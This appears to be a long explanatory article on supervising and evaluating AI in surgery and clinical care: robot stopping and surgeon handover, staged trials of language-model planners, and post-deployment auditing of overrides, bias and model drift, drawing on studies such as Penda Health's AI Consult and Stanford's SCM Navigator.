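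RoboAssist slows down as it walks towards the surgeon's working area and stops at the edge. A surgical robot could do the same around arteries and nerves. A single speed limit for the whole operation would make it needlessly slow where there is nothing nearby to injure. Another option is to limit the length of each movement. MedVLA takes about ten seconds to make a decision, and an instrument moving continuously at 5 mm per second would travel 50 mm in that time. MedVLA's needle instead takes one small step and waits, so a mistake can move it no further than the length of that step.

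Designers also have to decide what the robot does after it stops. RoboAssist's emergency stop stays on until someone resets it, so the robot can't start moving again just because the alarm has cleared. Holding still is a sensible default in empty space, but not always inside the body. The liver moves with each breath, so a rigid instrument that holds its position could tear it. Letting go can also be unsafe, because a grasper may be holding a vessel closed. Designers therefore have to choose a safe response for each step in advance.

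### Taking over after a long wait

A reaction time of 1 second assumes that the surgeon is watching closely and already knows what to do. After an uneventful hour, the surgeon may first have to notice the alarm, work out what the robot was doing and get both hands on the controls. The studies of SRT-H, SuFIA, RoboAssist and MedVLA don't report how long this takes. Krieger told Science Friday that his team ran SRT-H slowly so that people could intervene, but nobody had to in any of the eight procedures, so the experiment didn't test a handover.

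The closest evidence comes from other kinds of monitoring. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), a driving simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. A surgical instrument moving at 5 mm per second would travel between 9.5 mm and about 13 cm in that time.

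Those drivers had no reason to hurry, and a surgeon at a console may be more alert, so the figures aren't estimates of surgeons' reaction times. But a single average would be a poor basis for a safety margin, because the slowest driver took more than ten times as long as the fastest. Fatigue could make the problem worse. Krieger suggests that surgeons who are tired late in the day could watch the robot do part of an operation and intervene if necessary. This would rest their hands but give them a long monitoring task when they are least able to concentrate.

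One alternative is shared control, which keeps the surgeon partly in control throughout. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes how the STAR robot blends the surgeon's commands with the software's according to how certain the software is. The surgeon is therefore already involved when a problem occurs. However, if the software is confident but wrong, the surgeon has less influence when they need to correct it.

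A robot can also ask for help before a dangerous step rather than during it. While the clip applier is open and the duct is not under tension, a surgeon could examine the anatomy for a minute with little risk to the patient. Once the clip has started to close, even a one-second response may be too late. Planned pauses before clipping and cutting would therefore make the surgeon's reaction time much less important, provided the surgeon examines the anatomy before pressing "continue".

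## What clinical evidence would show that supervised plans are safe?

To show whether patients are safe when clinicians supervise a language model's plans, researchers would need a randomised comparison of surgeons working with and without the model, measuring outcomes in thousands of patients. Tests on stored cases, simulators and animal tissue can't show this. The evidence from real care so far comes mainly from preoperative paperwork, messages to patients after orthopaedic surgery, and general primary care.

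### Five stages of testing

Researchers can test a planning system in stages that gradually expose patients to more risk. The table shows how this could work for a model that plans gallbladder removals.

| Stage | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective cases | The model writes plans from old records | How often plans contradict the record, a guideline or an expert panel | Whether surgeons would catch the errors |
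| Simulation | Surgeons use the model on invented or replayed cases, some with planted errors | How many errors surgeons catch and how long checking takes | Whether they behave the same way with real patients |
| Silent running | The model writes plans for current patients, but their surgeons don't see them | How the model copes with incomplete records and how often it disagrees with surgeons | How surgeons would respond to the plans |
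| Small supervised use | A few trained surgeons see the plans and decide whether to follow them | Whether the workflow is practical, and which faults are common | Rare harms, and whether patients do better than without the model |
| Randomised comparison | Researchers assign surgeons or patients at random to work with or without the model | Whether access to the model changes decisions and outcomes | Harms too rare for the size of the trial, and the effects of later versions |

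Silent running matters because old records may already contain the surgeon's decision. If a surgeon's note lists the equipment for keyhole surgery, a model that recommends keyhole surgery may only be repeating the surgeon's choice. With a current patient, the software can save the model's plan before the surgeon writes one.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a large study of a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and decisions, and marks them green, yellow or red. About half of the clinicians in the study saw the alerts. For the others, the software recorded the alerts but hid them. By the end of the study, about 40% of visits in the group with hidden alerts finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 20% in the group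 that could see them.

Silent running also raises an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in the hidden group. During that visit, AI Consult had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Nobody can know whether seeing the alerts would have saved the patient, but anyone planning a silent test should decide beforehand who will review the hidden output and when they may intervene.

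Two frameworks can help researchers organise these stages. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for small, early studies of AI in live care. Researchers who follow it describe the users, how they worked with the system, any errors, and any software changes during the study. IDEAL is a framework for surgical innovation with five stages: idea (trying a new method on a few patients), development (refining it), exploration (extending it to more surgeons), assessment (comparing it with existing care) and long-term study (following patients for years). DECIDE-AI fits best with the development and exploration stages, while a randomised trial belongs to assessment. IDEAL's order suits surgical planning because surgeons need practice with a new method, and a trial that starts too early may mostly measure their inexperience. Following either framework doesn't make a system safe. As Barone and colleagues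 note, DECIDE-AI can make a study's reporting clearer but does not certify that the system works.

### Why test the clinician and the model together?

A model's score alone is a poor guide to how well clinicians will do with its help. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use conventional references, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

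GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. A hospital that looked only at this figure would have expected a large benefit that physicians using the model did not get. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, because the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 and gave it each case in full, while the physicians chose what to ask. The 92% also comes from only three runs through the cases. Trials should still test physicians using the model in their own way, because that is how a hospital's patients would be treated.

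Goh and colleagues also ran the later trial, with 92 physicians and five written cases, in which GPT-4 raised scores for patient management by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. This gain is 4.5 points larger than the one for diagnosis in the earlier trial, but the difference has a confidence interval of roughly −2.6 to 11.6, so chance could explain it. The two trials therefore don't establish that GPT-4 helps more with management than with diagnosis. The extra time may also have contributed to the gain, since physicians who spend longer on a case may improve their plan without any advice.

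Newer trials have found larger benefits in diagnosis, but the size of the gain depends partly on the comparison group. Cusacovich and colleagues found a gain of about 12 points in simulated consultations, but their comparison group could not consult outside references, while the one in Goh's trial could. Some of the 12 points may therefore come from having any help at all. Wu and colleagues found that the gap between models and the physicians who use them persisted with GPT-5.4, a newer model.

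Few of these experiments involve surgeons. In one that does, reported by Barone and colleagues, 40 surgical residents practised simulated consultations about weight-loss surgery. Those who trained with a structured communication framework guided by a language model did better on several measures than those who studied on their own. The trial can't separate the effect of the model from that of the framework, and better communication doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice of operation.

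### What have studies in real care measured?

Studies of patient care have measured time, the quality of decisions and what happens to patients. A benefit on one measure doesn't guarantee a benefit on the others.

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PEACH crossover trial, 272 preoperative encounters | Time | No significant saving overall |
| Penda quality-improvement study, 39,849 visits | Decision quality | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors |
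| Penda randomised trial, 9,347 patients analysed | Decision quality | Diagnoses and treatment plans more often appropriate |
| Penda randomised trial, same patients | Patient outcome | Treatment failed in 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without; not significant after adjustment |
| Orthopaedic trial, 300 patients | Patient outcome | Better early recovery, but no significant difference at six months |

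Ke (2024) reported that PEACH, a chatbot that helps with preoperative assessment, was 97.9% accurate on 240 clinical scenarios. The later crossover trial, in which the same physicians worked with and without PEACH, shows that an accurate system doesn't necessarily save time. PEACH did save time for patients of moderate complexity and for more experienced physicians, according to the review *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*. These subgroup results need confirmation, because a trial that examines enough subgroups is likely to find a benefit in some of them by chance.

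The PEACH trial also counted 26 encounters in the group without the chatbot because physicians did not use it on days when they were supposed to. This would make PEACH look faster than it was if physicians skipped it for their most difficult patients, and slower if they skipped it for easy ones. Keeping every encounter in its assigned group avoids this problem. The trial also had only 14 physicians, so the habits of a few could have influenced the result.

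Checking a model's draft can use up the time the draft saves. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial in Kyoto in which 17 physicians wrote discharge documents for simulated patients. Those who edited a model's draft finished each summary about 59 seconds sooner on average, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost.

The Penda studies provide the most evidence on decision quality, but in them the clinician writes the plan and the software comments on it, which is the reverse of the arrangement used for surgical plans. In the quality-improvement study, independent physicians rated a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the alerts. They found about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits when clinicians had seen them. But the raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompted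 clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Clinicians also could not have relied on a green mark to rule out treatment errors. The raters found such errors in 34% of visits in which the tool's final mark for the treatment was green, compared with 68% when it was red.

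Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis.

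Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI Consult group than in the comparison group, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The raw and adjusted results probably differ because the groups had different mixes of clinics and clinicians. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the other. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large effect is unlikely.

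Good advice may have had little effect on patients because clinicians often didn't follow it. An expert panel judged about 92% of 1,000 red-alert outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4%. It rated 4.2% of the outputs unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so following every alert would not have been safe.

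In the quality-improvement study, Penda coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The randomised trial added no such incentives. The median visit was more than three minutes longer with AI Consult in the quality-improvement study, but 11 minutes in both groups of the trial. Coached clinicians may have spent more time acting on alerts, though the studies weren't designed to test this. A surgical trial should therefore describe the training and supervision as carefully as the software.

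The orthopaedic trial is closer to surgery, but it tested communication after an operation, not the choice of operation. Patients received messages either from a GPT-4-based agent on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, or from physicians as usual. Only 261 of the 300 patients remained in follow-up, and dropout differed between the two groups. Barone and colleagues also note that response accuracy was lower and that the researchers registered the trial late, which makes it harder to confirm that they chose their outcomes in advance. The trial does not show that such an agent can safely recognise complications.

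Patients' own reports can be a misleading measure of safety. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. Patients may have been more satisfied when they got the antibiotic they expected. A trial of communication before prostate cancer surgery, reported by The ASCO Post, measured patients' anxiety and clinicians' workload. Both are worth improving, but neither shows whether patients had the right operation.

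### A trial for surgical plans

A good trial would show how advice changes each surgeon's decision as well as how patients do afterwards. Barone and colleagues propose several elements of such a design. For gallbladder surgery, it could work like this:

1. The surgeon reads the record, examines the patient and writes a first plan.
2. Surgeons in one group then see the model's plan. Those in the other group reread the record and reconsider their plan without advice.
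3. Every surgeon writes a final plan and gives a reason for any change. The software saves the exact advice and the version of the model.
4. Three surgeons from other hospitals rate the first and final plans as acceptable, unacceptable or impossible to judge. They use only the information available at the time and don't know which plans involved the model.
5. Researchers who don't know the patient's group record complications, repeat operations and whether the result matched what the patient wanted.

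The second group has to reconsider because people sometimes correct their own mistakes on a second look. The invented results below, for 1,000 patients in each group, show why this matters.

| First plan → final plan | With the model's advice | Reconsidering without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable → acceptable | 90 | 40 |
| Acceptable → unacceptable | 30 | 10 |
| Acceptable both times | 770 | 790 |
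| Unacceptable both times | 110 | 160 |

With advice, the number of acceptable plans rises from 800 to 860. Reconsidering alone adds 30, so the advice accounts for only the other 30. Without the comparison group, all 60 would appear to come from the model.

That average gain also hides 20 additional harmful changes (30 compared with 10). If the 50 additional beneficial changes mostly improve pain relief and the 20 harmful ones lead to unnecessary open surgery, the model may do more harm than good. The researchers should therefore grade the severity of each change and decide before the trial how much additional harm would be unacceptable.

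Researchers can use the saved advice to measure overreliance directly. Overreliance can occur only when the surgeon's first plan was acceptable and the advice was wrong. Suppose this happened in 60 of the 1,000 cases, and surgeons switched to the wrong plan in 24 of them. The overreliance rate would be 40% of the cases where it was possible, even though those 24 cases are only 2.4% of the total.

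Surgeons who decide on a plan before seeing the model's may be less influenced by it, so the trial could underestimate the harm in a hospital where surgeons see the model's plan first. A third group could use the system as the hospital intends, without recording a first plan. Researchers couldn't count changes of mind in that group, but they could compare its final plans and patient outcomes with those of the other groups.

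Randomizing surgeons, as the Penda trial did with its clinicians, is less likely to hide the model's effect than randomizing each surgeon's patients. In the quality-improvement study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, which suggests that the clinicians learned from them. A surgeon who used the model for some patients could likewise apply what they learned to the others, making the two groups look more alike. But surgeons and hospitals differ in skill and in the patients they treat, so the trial needs many of both.

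The adjudicators will also disagree with each other. Korom and colleagues trained their raters and gave them examples of each score, but agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement makes a real difference between groups harder to detect. Having several surgeons rate each plan would help, as would measuring outcomes that need less judgement, such as a repeat operation.

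An independent safety board should be able to stop the trial. The board for the Penda trial held an early review after the first 1,000 participants. A surgical trial would need its first review sooner, because a faulty plan could injure several patients before the trial reached 1,000 participants.

### How many patients without harm are enough?

If 300 patients come to no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%. Suppose the chance of harm is p for each patient and one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's. The probability of seeing no harm in n patients is:

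(1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of harm is 1% per patient, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 patients is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A run of 300 safe cases would therefore be unusual at that risk, but it would not rule out a lower one. At a risk of 3 in 1,000, the chance of such a run is about 41%.

Setting the probability at 5% gives a convenient rule for the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

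highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

To exclude a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 or more, a trial needs about 3,000 patients without a single harm. If one patient is harmed, it needs about 4,700. The number also rises when patients share surgeons, because patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar outcomes. The Penda trial allowed for this by planning for 1.5 times as many patients, an adjustment that would raise 3,000 to 4,500. Patients who drop out don't count towards the total, and their absence can make the harm rate look too low if some of them left because of a complication.

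Even 300 safe operations may be a weak test of the surgeons' supervision. If plans contain severe errors at the lowest rate in the NOHARM benchmark, 2.9%, about nine of the 300 plans would have one. Even if surgeons caught all nine, by the same calculation they could still be missing up to 28% of such errors in the long run. Simulations with planted errors can measure how often surgeons catch errors with far fewer cases, although surgeons may be more alert in a simulation.

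Determining whether the model caused a harm requires a comparison group, because some patients have complications even after a good plan. It also requires many more patients than the rule of three does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group, and more to account for patients who share a surgeon.

The Penda trial's designers chose its size to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Hospital admission or death occurred in 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without, too few for a useful comparison. Later calculations suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events could require more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their summary but caution that the trial can't establish that rare harms are equally common with and without it.

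### What if the model changes during the trial?

A trial is easier to interpret if it tests the same version of a system throughout. The Penda trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o with fixed settings and instructions, and Cusacovich and colleagues allowed no updates or bug fixes after their study began. But the results may describe an outdated system. The Penda trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, when hospitals could already choose newer models.

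Changing a tool or how it is used partway through a study can make it impossible to tell what caused an improvement. In the first month of the quality-improvement study, Penda adjusted AI Consult's instructions and alert thresholds and made it faster. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool during that month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards. By then Penda had also begun coaching clinicians more actively, so either the better software or the coaching could explain the larger effect. Korom and colleagues based their main results on the later period, which at least excluded most of the early adjustments.

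A surgical trial that lasts several years may need a plan for updating the model. Before switching, the researchers could run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, including every case in which the old version made a serious error. They could then run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks without showing surgeons its plans. If it passed both tests, all the surgeons in the model group could switch on the same day, and the researchers would report the results for each version separately.

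When a language model is updated during a trial, harm-free cases from the old version don't automatically count as evidence that the new version is safe. If 2,000 patients are treated without harm before the update and 1,000 after it, the highest plausible rate of harm for the new version is about 3 in 1,000. Combining the two periods would lower that figure to about 1 in 1,000, but researchers would first need evidence that the update didn't affect the plans or the way surgeons use them.

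If the researchers find a dangerous fault in the model, they should stop using it, correct the fault and test the new version before resuming, because it would be wrong to keep exposing patients to the fault for the sake of a cleaner comparison.

Changes to what clinicians see on the screen need the same care as changes to the model. In early tests at Penda, clinicians who saw no alert waited in case one was coming, so the designers added a green tick to show that the check had found no problem. The tick shortened the wait, but it could also discourage clinicians from checking for themselves, as could a green traffic light beside a recommendation.

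## What can be learned from overrides and outcomes after a system is in use?

Hospitals can learn where a planning system fails from the plans clinicians change or reject, but they also need to check plans that nobody questioned. Clinicians comment mostly on cases the software flags, so their comments can make a system look safer than it is. The main surgical evidence comes from a language model that selects patients for extra medical care, not one that plans operations.

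### A slower feedback loop

A robot can correct a movement within seconds. Correcting the system behind the plans takes weeks or months:

1. Record. The software saves the plan as the model wrote it, the model version, the clinician's edits and final decision, the reason for any change and, later, the patient's outcome.
2. Review. Clinicians who didn't treat the patient examine a selection of cases and decide what went wrong.
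3. Change. The hospital corrects the cause, which may be the model, its instructions, the patient record or the screen that clinicians use.
4. Retest. The team runs the new version on stored cases, including some that nobody looked at while designing the change.
5. Release. Clinicians start using the new version, and the software logs its plans under a new version number.

Suppose a model's orders for a gallbladder removal leave out a second dose of antibiotic, and the anaesthetist adds it because the operation is likely to run long. A log that records only "edited" is of little use. If it also records the reason and the model's version, the hospital can check whether that version left out the dose for other long operations too.

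*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes such a log at a hospital for traditional Chinese medicine in Shenzhen. Physicians can accept a language model's assessment, modify it and record a reason, or reject it and write their own. They don't have to give a reason for accepting an assessment, so an acceptance doesn't show how much they checked. Recording whether they opened the patient's chart could help show this.

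### Choosing surgical patients for extra care

At Stanford Health Care, hospitalists (doctors who specialise in treating inpatients) help surgeons care for patients with conditions such as diabetes or heart failure, an arrangement called surgical co-management. In *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool*, Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026) studied SCM Navigator, a system that suggests which patients need co-management.

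The day before surgery, OpenAI's o3-mini language model compares the anaesthetic assessment and medication list with written criteria. It returns "affirmative", "maybe" or "negative", with a short explanation. A hospitalist makes the decision and can record it as yes or no.

Between September 2025 and February 2026, the tool screened 6,193 cases and flagged 1,582 as affirmative or maybe. Hospitalists recorded a decision in 1,077 of the screened cases (17%). In those cases, the tool had flagged 94% of the patients they wanted to co-manage (sensitivity) and left 74% of the others unflagged (specificity).

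The hospitalists said yes to 19 patients whom the tool had marked negative. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 19 charts:

- In seven cases, the written criteria were too narrow. One patient had an active substance use problem, which wasn't on the list.
- In three, the hospitalist had apparently overlooked that an outside medical group was caring for the patient.
- In three, the hospitalist had probably clicked "yes" by mistake.
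- In two, the anaesthetic note was missing or incomplete.
- In two, the patient developed a complication that the tool could not have known about.
- In two, the model got it wrong even though the note clearly listed a qualifying condition.

A better model might therefore have fixed only two of the 19. Adding criteria could have fixed seven, and a clearer screen might have prevented up to six. Without the chart review, the hospital could have spent months improving the model instead.

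### How selective feedback misleads

Suppose 1,000 patients need care and a tool flags 800 of them, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Clinicians comment on 30% of the flagged patients (240) and 5% of the unflagged ones (10). Among the 250 patients with comments, the tool flagged 240, so its sensitivity appears to be 96%. In general:

apparent sensitivity = (s × a) ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Here s is the true sensitivity. Among patients who need care, a is the share of flagged patients who get a comment and b is the share of unflagged patients who do. Commenting on both groups at the same rate matters more here than the number of comments. If clinicians commented on 5% of each group, they would leave only 50 comments, but the apparent sensitivity would be the correct 80%.

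At Stanford, hospitalists gave feedback on about 31% of flagged cases but only 13% of unflagged ones. Results based only on the cases with feedback are therefore subject to what statisticians call partial verification bias. The last column below estimates how many patients the hospitalists would have chosen if they had given feedback on every case.

| Tool's answer | All cases | Cases with feedback | Hospitalist said yes | Estimated yes in all cases |
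|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 | 272 | 894 |
| Maybe | 153 | 52 | 12 | 35 |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 | 19 | 148 |

On these estimates, sensitivity falls from 94% to about 86% (929 of 1,077 patients), and specificity rises from 74% to about 87%. The 86% figure is uncertain because it depends on only 19 missed patients. Chance variation in that number alone could put sensitivity between about 80% and 91%.

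The correction assumes that, within each row, the cases with feedback resemble those without it. The figure of 148 is too high if hospitalists commented mainly on unflagged patients who looked doubtful, and too low if they sometimes clicked "no" without opening the chart. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies (2025)* treats the unchecked cases as missing data, and the right correction depends on why they are missing. Reweighting can't remove the bias when clinicians comment because they suspect an error that doesn't show in the recorded data.

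The hospitalists' decisions are also an imperfect standard. Before the tool went into use, three reviewers agreed on the right answer for 232 past cases. Hospitalists had identified 55% of the eligible patients during routine care, while the version of the tool that Stanford later adopted identified 91%. If hospitalists also spotted 55% of the patients the tool missed after it went into use, 19 recorded misses would mean about 35 actual misses.

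Some apparent false alarms were also correct. Wang and colleagues examined 30 flagged patients whom hospitalists had turned down as not complex enough, and found that the hospitalist had overlooked clear qualifying conditions in 12. Barone and colleagues point out that the hospitalists knew the tool's recommendation when they decided, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence.

### Checking a random sample

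A hospital can avoid selective feedback by choosing at random which unflagged cases to review. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose reviewing every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. They illustrate the method with an algorithm that detects breast cancer recurrence, using the records of 3,336 patients. The method would also work for a language model.

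Suppose the tool in the earlier example leaves 5,000 patients unflagged. Reviewers check 250 of them at random and find ten who needed care. Each reviewed chart represents 20 patients, so:

estimated missed patients = 5,000 × 10 ÷ 250 = 200

Reviewing the flagged patients shows that 800 needed care, so the estimated sensitivity is 800 ÷ (800 + 200), or 80%. Tang and colleagues' formulas give a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 88%. With 1,000 charts and the same rate of missed patients, the interval would narrow to 75% to 84%. At ten minutes a chart, the smaller sample would take about 42 hours to review and the larger one about 167.

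A hospital can sometimes get a more precise estimate from the same number of charts by using the first batch to learn which groups the missed patients belong to. If most are older patients with several illnesses, reviewers can check more charts from that group and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, this improved precision when missed cases were concentrated in certain risk groups but helped little when the risk scores were uninformative.

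The method assumes that chart review is always right. Reviewers should at least not know which patients the tool flagged, because that could influence their answers. They can also miss errors. *One note in three (2026)* cites a software vendor's preprint in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. Some of the automated reviewer's extra findings may be false alarms, but a hospital could have a second clinician check them.

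### Teaching a model its reviewers' mistakes

Clinicians often accept potentially harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, where an early version of AI Consult used GPT-4o, and judged 115 of the tool's responses potentially harmful. Based on the final records, clinicians appeared to follow this advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, which together make up more than half.

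An override doesn't prove that the advice was wrong. In the later randomised trial at Penda, Agweyu and colleagues reported that experts rated most of the alerts safe and appropriate but considered most clinicians' responses to red alerts unjustified.

These mistakes can spread to the model if developers train it on clinicians' decisions. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends dashboards that record whether clinicians accept or override an alert, so that false alerts can be used as training data. In the earlier example of 1,000 suggestions, based on the gallbladder study, surgeons accepted 753, of which 61 were wrong, and rejected 247, of which 208 were correct. If a developer labelled accepted suggestions "good" and rejected ones "bad", 8% of the "good" labels and 84% of the "bad" labels would be wrong.

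When a model is trained on surgeons' decisions, their random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but the mistakes they share don't. Suppose surgeons nearly always notice a plan for the wrong side of the body but rarely notice a missing antibiotic dose. A model trained on their decisions would learn to avoid wrong-side plans and to keep leaving out the dose. Surgeons would then accept more of its plans, which would look like progress even though the plans omitted the antibiotic as often as before.

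It is safer to use overrides to decide which cases to examine, and to have clinicians who haven't seen the model's plan supply the right answers for training. The cases should include some accepted plans chosen at random, because overrides alone can't reveal an error that everyone misses.

A hospital can also correct a system without retraining the model. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India (2026)* describes TRACE, in which a language model works with written rules that clinicians can read and edit. Its designers chose not to fine-tune the model because that would have put the medical policy in the model's weights, where clinicians could not read or change it. After the system went into use in June 2026, clinicians added 48 rules themselves.

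An editable rule can still be wrong, and feedback on TRACE may also be selective. Nurses marked 17.8% of flagged cases as unnecessary escalations, but in testing about 38% of TRACE's flags were wrong. The rates may differ because the patients were different or because nurses didn't mark every false alarm. Nurses didn't report more missed emergencies than before, but they could report only the ones they learned about.

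### Finding bias between groups

A clinician who reviews one plan at a time rarely notices group bias, and looking back over their own cases may not help. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of plans for men and 15% of plans for women. A surgeon who reviewed 20 plans for men and 20 for women, and caught every error, would find errors in an average of two plans for men and three for women. But about 40% of the time, by chance, no more of the women's plans than the men's would contain errors.

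For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. For rates of 10% and 15%, n is 683, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 685. Detecting a difference between 10% and 12.5% would take about 2,500 cases in each group. If the group with the higher error rate makes up only a tenth of patients, detecting a difference between 10% and 15% would take about 4,300 cases in total.

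These calculations assume that someone can identify the errors correctly. Counting overrides isn't enough, because surgeons who share the model's bias won't override it. If the model recommends a low dose of pain relief for women and surgeons consider that dose adequate, the override rates for men and women could be identical.

Identity-swap tests have already revealed sociodemographic bias in several language models, and they don't require anyone to judge each plan. A hospital could run 1,000 stored cases twice, changing only the patient's sex. If the model recommends stronger pain relief only for the man in 60 cases and only for the woman in 20, the difference is 4 percentage points in men's favour. Random variation would tend to produce roughly equal numbers in each direction. The hospital can run this test before releasing a new version, but the test doesn't show how clinicians edit the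 plans or what happens to patients.

An outcome audit compares measures such as pain scores, infections and readmissions between groups to detect those later effects. It can show that women have more pain after surgery even though the model's plans treat both sexes equally, perhaps because clinicians lower the doses. But groups can also differ in illness, home support or access to follow-up, so a difference in outcomes doesn't identify the cause. The log can help by showing whether a difference in treatment was already in the model's plan or came from a clinician's edit.

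A dashboard that compares many groups every month will also raise false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, an average of one would appear significant even if there were no bias. The hospital should choose its main comparisons in advance and check any new finding on later cases.

### When the system drifts

A system's performance can drift when its supplier updates the model, the mix of patients changes, or staff start writing notes differently. Barone and colleagues warn that an update can alter triage advice even when the patient information is unchanged and the screen looks familiar. Clinicians may then trust the new version because the old one was reliable.

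In the Stanford development tests, GPT-4o found 94% of eligible patients, while GPT-4o-mini found 23% using the same workflow. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5 and o3-mini each found 91% and GPT-4.1 found 86%. A hospital that switched models to save money or get the latest version could lose much of the benefit, even if it kept the same instructions.

Waiting for errors to accumulate is a slow way to detect a bad update. A hospital that checks 100 plans a month would need almost seven months to collect 685 cases from the new version. Testing the new version on stored cases can reveal a large fall in performance before release, but it won't reveal a problem caused by new kinds of patients, so the hospital also needs to keep sampling current cases.

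How carefully clinicians check plans can also change over time. If the share of plans they override falls from 15% to 5%, the model may have improved or they may have stopped checking. Auditing a random sample of the model's original plans can help distinguish the two. If reviewers find as many errors as before, the model hasn't improved. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends comparing override rates by specialty, ward, seniority and role. The average override rate could look normal even if senior doctors reject most of a system's advice and junior doctors accept most of it.

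### When should a hospital suspend a system?

Before a hospital starts using a system, it should decide which findings would make it stop. A single case may be enough if the error is serious and likely to recur, such as a software fault that attaches plans to the wrong patients. For more common errors, the hospital needs a threshold that allows for chance variation.

Suppose it audits 100 random plans a month, accepts a 5% error rate and suspends the system if it finds ten or more errors.

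| True error rate | Chance of suspension in a given month |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |

The hospital will probably suspend the system within a month if the error rate triples, but the audit could easily miss a doubling in the first month. The 3% monthly chance of a false alarm also adds up to about 29% over a year. A lower threshold for extra checks can help. For instance, the hospital could respond to eight errors by auditing another 200 plans before deciding whether to suspend the system.

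The framework paper suggests that if a system's alerts keep increasing without a matching rise in clinical action, the hospital should adjust the system, redesign the workflow or consider withdrawing the system. But clinicians may be ignoring good alerts, so the hospital should check a sample before it reduces the number of alerts.

Any threshold for suspending a system should take account of what would replace it. If Stanford suspended its triage tool, hospitalists would have to find patients themselves, and in the development cases they had found only 55%. A tool whose sensitivity fell from 86% to 75% might still be safer than no tool. The comparison would differ for a model that writes drug orders if pharmacists and anaesthetists could write them reliably without it. Suspension is practical only if staff have the time and skills to take over.

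### Errors that nobody reports

Mandatory and voluntary incident reports both leave out errors that nobody notices or connects with the software. They can also leave out errors that cause no injury. In the Kenyan record review, follow-up found no adverse patient outcomes from the harmful recommendations. An incident system that counted only injuries would have missed all 67 cases in which clinicians followed bad advice.

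Wang and colleagues report no patient safety events in the triage tool's first six months, but they describe no systematic search for them. If the tool missed a patient with heart failure who later became breathless, staff might record a complication of surgery and never look up the tool's answer. To find such misses, the hospital would need to start from the recorded complications and check the tool's answers in the log.

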